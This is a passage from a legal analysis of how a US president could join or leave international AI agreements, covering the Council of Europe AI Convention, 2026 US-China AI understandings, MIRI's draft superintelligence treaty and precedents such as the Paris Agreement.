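When the United States signed the convention, the federal government had fairly detailed rules for its own use of AI. President Joe Biden issued an executive order on AI in October 2023. In March 2024, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, told agencies to assess, test and monitor AI systems that could affect people's rights or safety. Rotenberg notes that the State Department presented the convention as consistent with OMB's guidance and with executive orders from several administrations.

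President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, and OMB replaced its guidance that April. The new guidance still requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, keep humans involved and offer people a way to appeal. Those requirements cover much of Article 16 and part of Article 14.

The new guidance dropped the earlier requirement to look for and reduce algorithmic discrimination. Also in April 2025, Trump ordered agencies to move away from "disparate impact" claims, which treat a neutral practice as discriminatory because of its effects. This makes it harder to cite federal policy as one of the measures "aimed at overcoming inequalities" that Article 10 requires. But Article 10 ties that duty to each country's existing obligations, and the Constitution and civil rights statutes still prohibit discrimination by federal agencies.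 The United States could probably still comply, though other parties might question its record.

Two statutes limit the president's discretion over the guidance. The AI in Government Act of 2020 directs OMB to advise agencies on using AI, including how to reduce discriminatory effects, and the Advancing American AI Act of 2022 added further requirements. These statutes are the nearest equivalent to the Clean Air Act in the Paris debate, but they provide weaker support because Congress left most of the guidance's content to the executive branch. A president could satisfy both statutes with guidance that fell short of the convention's requirements.

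For companies, the United States would almost certainly have to choose "other appropriate measures". It could cite the Federal Trade Commission's power to stop unfair or deceptive practices, the laws against discrimination in hiring, housing and lending, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary risk management framework. If a president instead copied Norway's declaration, those laws would leave large gaps, because they do not generally require companies to manage the risks of AI systems throughout their life cycle or to give people enough information to contest a decision. Only Congress could impose those requirements across the economy.

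Article 26's requirement of independent oversight may be the hardest for the federal government to meet under existing law. The likely overseers are inspectors general, the watchdogs Congress placed inside federal agencies, and the agencies' civil rights and privacy offices. The explanatory report allows oversight from within government if the overseers are independent enough of the officials they supervise. But Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025, which makes their independence easier to dispute. These offices also weren't designed to check compliance with an AI treaty, so a cautious lawyer might want Congress to assign that job.

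### What earlier agreements suggest

The closest Council of Europe precedent supports going through the Senate. The United States, as a non-member, also helped draft the organisation's 2001 Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which has a federal clause that the AI Convention's drafters cited as a model. President George W. Bush sent the Budapest Convention to the Senate in 2003. His administration said that existing federal law, with some reservations and declarations, already met the convention's requirements. The Senate consented in 2006.

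So the Bush administration did not treat the adequacy of existing law as a reason to avoid a Senate vote. But the Budapest Convention requires countries to criminalize certain conduct, and it covers extradition and evidence sharing. Extradition treaties usually go to the Senate anyway. The AI Convention contains nothing comparable, so the precedent is less decisive than the agreements' shared origin suggests.

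The UN convention on the rights of people with disabilities is a less favourable precedent for a president who wants to act alone. The Obama administration told the Senate that American law already met the convention's standards and that joining would require no new legislation. In December 2012 senators voted 61 to 38 in favour, five votes short of two thirds. Obama did not join it as an executive agreement afterwards, although he joined the Minamata Convention on mercury that way the next year. Human rights agreements have usually gone to the Senate, and this one did too, despite the strong argument that existing law was enough.

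ACTA, which the Obama administration defended as consistent with existing law, is weak evidence for the opposite view. The United States signed it in October 2011 but never finished joining. The European Parliament rejected the agreement in July 2012, and it never entered into force. The episode suggests that government lawyers would defend the theory in public, but Congress and the courts never had to respond to a finished agreement based on it.

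### The best case for each route

A president's lawyers would be unwise to rely only on the convention's consistency with existing law, because Hathaway and colleagues attack that argument. The lawyers could also cite the president's constitutional power to communicate with other governments, which covers reporting, exchanging information and attending the conference of the parties. For the promises about federal agencies, they could add the president's authority to supervise those agencies and the two statutes on government AI.

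They could also cite the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which directs the executive to support cooperation with "strategic allies" on research into trustworthy AI and its assessment. That law covers research, not human rights, and does not mention binding agreements. But the 1969 environmental statute cited for Minamata was also general, and Hathaway and colleagues accepted it as plausible authority. If the president also used the federal reservation and chose "other appropriate measures" for companies, the United States would be promising little beyond what its government already does.

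Opponents would answer that the Convention would require the government to keep doing what it already does. OMB can rewrite its guidance in a few months, but if the United States joined, changing that guidance too much could put the country in breach.

They could also apply Bodansky's test for whether a president could safely join a climate agreement alone. The AI Convention clearly fails one part, because it does not elaborate a treaty the Senate approved. Its duties to adopt or maintain measures also go beyond procedure, much like the Paris duty to pursue domestic measures. It probably meets the condition on new legislation if the president makes the narrowest available choices.

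Bodansky's condition that the agreement create no new duties to pay is a smaller problem. Article 23 requires parties from outside the Council of Europe to help pay for the conference. But each of these countries negotiates its own contribution, and the explanatory report allows it to limit its payment to what its legislature has approved. The sums would presumably be small.

The opponents have the stronger argument from past practice, but the president's lawyers have the stronger one about whether the country needs new legislation. Joining without the Senate would be legally defensible with the federal reservation and a narrow declaration on companies, though more open to challenge than joining Paris was. It would be very hard to defend with a declaration like Norway's.

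Congress could remove most of the doubt by passing a short statute authorising the president to join. The bill might need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, but that is fewer than the 67 required for an Article II treaty when every senator is present.

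## Which other AI agreements could a president make alone, and how long would they last?

A president can make an AI agreement alone most easily when it governs only what the executive branch does. If an agreement limits what private companies may build, the president will usually need a new law from Congress. A later president can withdraw from either kind of agreement, and Senate consent protects against withdrawal less than people often assume.

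### The 2026 understandings with China

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Analysts told the network that the summit had produced no major breakthrough but its working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

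The U.S. and Chinese governments published separate accounts, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for AI, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council described the same dialogue and channel but called the technology AI. The White House expected the next talks "by November 2026", while China expected them "in November 2026".

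Whether a commitment binds a country under international law depends on whether the governments intended it to, and lawyers judge that mainly from the wording. Binding agreements usually have signatures, precise duties and clauses on when they start and how they end. The September passages have none of these, which suggests that they are non-binding. They record that the two sides "agreed", but that word could describe either kind of commitment.

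The president could have made the channel binding anyway. In June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a memorandum setting up the Washington–Moscow hotline. As an executive agreement, it took effect the same day, without a Senate vote. Talking to foreign governments is a core presidential power, and a hotline places no duties on anyone outside government.

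The terms of the November understanding are less clear. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that use AI. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent also said, more narrowly, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the second might not.

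China's official account does not settle which version is right, because it mentions no military agreement. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says only that the two countries should coordinate on AI safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Trump told NBC that the leaders favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that more than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

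On this evidence, the understanding is a political statement with disputed contents. It may not count as a non-binding instrument, since that term normally means a written text. Joe Biden and Xi had made a firmer commitment in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. That statement was also non-binding, but both governments published it.

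A president who wanted to turn the Shenzhen understanding into a binding agreement could cite the power to command the armed forces. But a federal arms control statute bars the executive from using statutory authority to commit the United States to limit its forces or weapons "in a militarily significant manner" without an Article II treaty or further legislation. A promise to keep a person in the chain of command might fall below that threshold, particularly if it matched existing Pentagon policy, but a ban on a class of autonomous weapons probably would not. A president could argue that the Constitution gives the commander in chief this power regardless of the statute, but would then be in the weakest of Justice Jackson's three categories of presidential power.

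### What the president must tell Congress

Congress does not approve agreements like these, but it has a right to be told about many of them. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 required the executive to send Congress the text of every binding agreement that did not go to the Senate as a treaty, generally within 60 days. It also required officials to put any binding oral agreement in writing. The act did not cover non-binding commitments, so a president could avoid reporting an agreement by making it non-binding.

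Congress narrowed that gap in December 2022, with changes that took effect the following September. The State Department must now send congressional leaders and the two foreign affairs committees a monthly report with the text of each agreement and a detailed explanation of the legal authority behind it. It must also publish most binding agreements, with that explanation, within 120 days after they take effect.

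The amended law also covers "qualifying" non-binding instruments. An instrument qualifies if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant effect on US foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority member of either foreign affairs committee asks about it in writing. A written arrangement for the US-China incident channel would probably qualify because of its expected effect on foreign policy.

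The Shenzhen understanding might fall outside the law, leaving Congress nothing to review even if the understanding is important. The 2022 amendments exempt non-binding instruments made under the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies, which are the bodies most likely to carry out a promise about military AI. And if the two leaders only talked, the State Department may have no text to send to Congress.

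### What the senators wanted

On 23 September 2026, just before the Washington summit, Senator Maria Cantwell and 16 colleagues wrote to Trump to encourage talks with Xi about AI. They wanted the two governments to discuss standards for developing and testing models, oversight and monitoring, human control of autonomous systems, and technical ways to verify that each side was complying. The Senate Commerce Committee's announcement of the letter, *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, describes the goal as a "formal agreement".

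That phrase could mean an Article II treaty, an executive agreement or a signed political declaration. The president could act alone on some of what the senators listed, such as human control of the government's own autonomous systems. However, no federal statute gives the executive a general power to impose mandatory testing standards on private companies.

The seventeen senators' letter asking for an agreement could not authorise one either, though a president's lawyers might cite their support as a sign that Congress was not hostile. The letter would not by itself make a non-binding deal reportable, because Cantwell is the senior minority member of the Commerce Committee and the reporting law gives the role of requesting a report to the foreign affairs committees.

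### A treaty to stop superintelligence

The technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a far more demanding draft agreement in November 2025. MIRI is a nonprofit that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. Under the draft, the United States and China would join first and other countries later.

MIRI's *Summary* of the draft describes limits based on the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. Developers would have to report any training run above 10²² FLOP and accept monitoring. The draft would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP. By 2025, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP each, which is more than ten times the 10²⁴ cap.

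The draft would also require anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost very roughly $500,000 in 2025, to move the hardware into a monitored facility. A new international body would inspect facilities and track chip sales, and the United States and China would each have a veto on the council overseeing it.

Almost every duty that would fall on private developers needs new legislation:

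| Duty on developers | What existing federal law offers | What Congress would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Stay below the training caps | No statute that clearly lets the government cap training | The caps and penalties for breaking them |
| Report monitored runs and hand over code and data | The Defense Production Act, which Biden used in 2023 to demand reports on very large training runs | Access for the international body, and power to pause a run |
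| Get approval from US and Chinese inspectors | Nothing comparable | The approval system and rules for inspections |
| Move large clusters into monitored facilities | No general power to move private chips | That power, and money for any compensation owed |
| Get approval for chip sales | Export controls on sales abroad | Controls on sales within the United States |
| Stop restricted research | Export controls on some technical information, and secrecy rules for nuclear research | A research ban that respects free speech |
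| Let employees report violations safely | Protections for particular industries and kinds of wrongdoing | Protection for AI workers who report to the new body |

A president could try to stretch existing statutes further. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that Congress must periodically renew, lets the government direct some materials and facilities for national defence. But using it to halt most frontier AI development would invite the objection that defeated the Clean Power Plan in *West Virginia v. EPA*, that an agency needs clear permission from Congress to take such an economically important step. The hardware rules are even closer to Truman's seizure of the steel mills, which the Supreme Court struck down in *Youngstown*.

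Even with Senate consent, the agreement MIRI has drafted would need legislation from Congress. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention, which MIRI uses as a model for short-notice inspections, in April 1997. Congress still had to pass a law in October 1998 that created criminal penalties and set rules for inspecting private plants, including when inspectors needed a warrant. MIRI's draft would similarly require each country to create or empower a domestic agency to enforce the research limits. A president could give that job to an existing department, but only Congress could provide the money and most of the powers.

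Some of the draft might be beyond Congress's power too. The Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that an international agreement cannot override the Constitution's protections for individuals. A ban on publishing certain algorithms would therefore face a First Amendment challenge however the United States joined. Companies could also object to Chinese inspectors having a say over lawful work in the United States.

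Both houses would have to legislate anyway, so they could approve the deal in the same act, as a congressional-executive agreement. The arms control statute allows that route, and Congress used it in 1972 for the first US-Soviet agreement limiting nuclear missiles. Tribe and other critics would still argue that a commitment this large should go to the Senate as a treaty.

MIRI does not expect governments to adopt the whole draft at once and suggests early steps, many of which a president could take alone. It proposes that the two countries begin by promising not to use AI for purposes such as attacking each other's critical infrastructure. They would then open secure lines between senior officials and tell each other about major training runs. The September incident channel resembles the proposed secure lines. The president could share what companies volunteered about their training runs,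 but would need legal authority to make them disclose more.

#### "Treaty" or "agreement"?

People who want such a deal disagree about what to call it. Some prefer "international agreement" because it is easier to sell to politicians, and some have heard that national security officials think less of people who ask for a "treaty". MIRI's leaders received advice that "agreement" attracts support more easily but also sounds easier to abandon. They kept "treaty" for the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, because they wanted to describe what they thought survival required, whether or not it was politically likely. The draft itself uses "agreement".

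The choice of word has no legal effect abroad, but in Washington "treaty" suggests a two-thirds Senate vote, so a campaigner who uses it may seem to have chosen the hardest route. It is only partly true that a treaty would be harder to abandon.

### In and out of Paris

The Paris Agreement shows how quickly an executive agreement can change with the presidency.

| President | Action | Took effect |
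|---|---|---|
| Trump | Gave notice of withdrawal on 4 November 2019 | 4 November 2020 |
| Biden | Accepted the agreement again on 20 January 2021 | 19 February 2021 |
| Trump | Ordered withdrawal on 20 January 2025, with notice reaching the UN on 27 January | 27 January 2026 |

Trump announced the first withdrawal in June 2017, but the agreement did not let a country give notice until three years after it entered into force, and withdrawal took effect a year after notice. The United States therefore remained a party for almost all of Trump's first term and was out for only 107 days. The three-year wait had expired by 2025, so the second withdrawal took only a year.

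The exit clause thus protected American membership for longer than the president's choice of legal form did. A party to the AI Convention can leave on little more than three months' notice. MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing country would have to cooperate with measures to ensure it could not build superintelligence after leaving. The incident channel and the Shenzhen understanding have no published notice period, so either government could drop them in a day.

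A country can also stay in an agreement without acting on it. Trump stopped carrying out the American climate target in 2017, three years before the United States formally left the Paris Agreement.

### Could a president rejoin Paris the same way?

Biden relied on Obama's route in 2021, when the UNFCCC and the Clean Air Act could both still support it. Trump has since acted against both.

On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to leave the UNFCCC, along with dozens of other international bodies and agreements. Withdrawal takes effect a year after the UN receives formal notice, so the United States could not leave before January 2027. Once it leaves, a president would have to rejoin the UNFCCC before rejoining the Paris Agreement, because only UNFCCC parties may belong to it.

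A future president would then have to rejoin the UNFCCC first. Jean Galbraith, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, has argued that a president can rejoin a treaty without a new Senate vote because the Senate never withdrew its original consent, which for the UNFCCC dates from 1992. Opponents can reply that the consent covered only one ratification, which a later president has undone. No court has decided the question, and a president who relied on the 1992 vote would take a larger legal risk than Obama or Biden did.

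A separate problem arose under the Clean Air Act in February 2026, when the EPA repealed its 2009 endangerment finding, the formal conclusion that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. The finding was the legal basis for federal limits on vehicle emissions. The agency argued that the act did not authorize it to regulate vehicle emissions to address global climate change. Health and environmental groups challenged the repeal in the federal appeals court in Washington.

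If the courts reject the agency's reading, a later administration could restore the finding, but if they accept it, only Congress could restore the power. Losing that power would not rule out rejoining Paris, because the targets are not binding and other laws, such as those on energy efficiency, could support some measures. But a president would find it harder to say that existing law was enough to meet an ambitious target.

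The 2016 legal basis would still largely work while the United States remains in the UNFCCC. After withdrawal, it would depend on an untested theory about old Senate votes, and much of its practical content would depend on the outcome of litigation over the endangerment finding.

### Does Senate consent make an agreement last?

The UNFCCC was an Article II treaty, and Trump ordered the withdrawal without asking the Senate. That revived an old dispute in 2026 over whether a president can leave a treaty alone, because the Constitution includes a procedure for making treaties but none for leaving them.

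The Supreme Court had its best chance to resolve the question in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979). President Carter had given notice that the United States would end its defence treaty with Taiwan, and Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. The Court ordered the case dismissed, but no majority of justices agreed on the reason. Four justices thought the dispute was a political question that courts should not answer. Justice Lewis Powell thought the case had come too early, because Congress as a whole had not confronted the president. Only Justice William Brennan would have ruled for Carter on the merits, and he relied on the narrow ground that the president's power to recognise foreign governments covered the decision to break with Taiwan.

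Defenders of presidential withdrawal rely mainly on recent precedent. George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and Trump left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019 and the Open Skies Treaty in 2020. The Senate had approved all three, and Congress did not stop any of the withdrawals. Defenders also compare leaving a treaty to dismissing a cabinet secretary, which a president can do without consulting the Senate even though the Senate confirmed the appointment.

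Critics of unilateral withdrawal compare treaties to statutes, because the Constitution makes both the supreme law of the land and a president cannot repeal a statute alone. Koh, who defended ACTA for the Obama administration, has proposed a "mirror principle", under which leaving an agreement should require about as much involvement from Congress as joining it did. This would protect Article II treaties and congressional-executive agreements, but not agreements the president made alone.

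The critics have a serious constitutional argument, but current practice favours the president, and a legal challenge would face the same obstacles Goldwater met. A Senate vote is therefore weak protection for an AI treaty unless Congress also restricts withdrawal by law. In December 2023, Congress passed a law forbidding the president to leave NATO without a two-thirds Senate vote or an act of Congress. The executive branch may not accept such limits. In 2020, the Justice Department concluded that Congress could not constitutionally make the president wait 120 days before giving notice of withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty.

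Withdrawal from a Senate-approved treaty can also last longer. Biden rejoined Paris by signing a document on his first day in office, but a president rejoining an Article II treaty might need 67 Senate votes again.

Domestic legislation offers firmer protection than either route. If Congress capped AI training by law to carry out an agreement with China, the cap would survive a president's withdrawal from the agreement, unless Congress had written the law to expire with it. The president could still enforce the cap weakly, but developers would remain legally bound until Congress changed the law.
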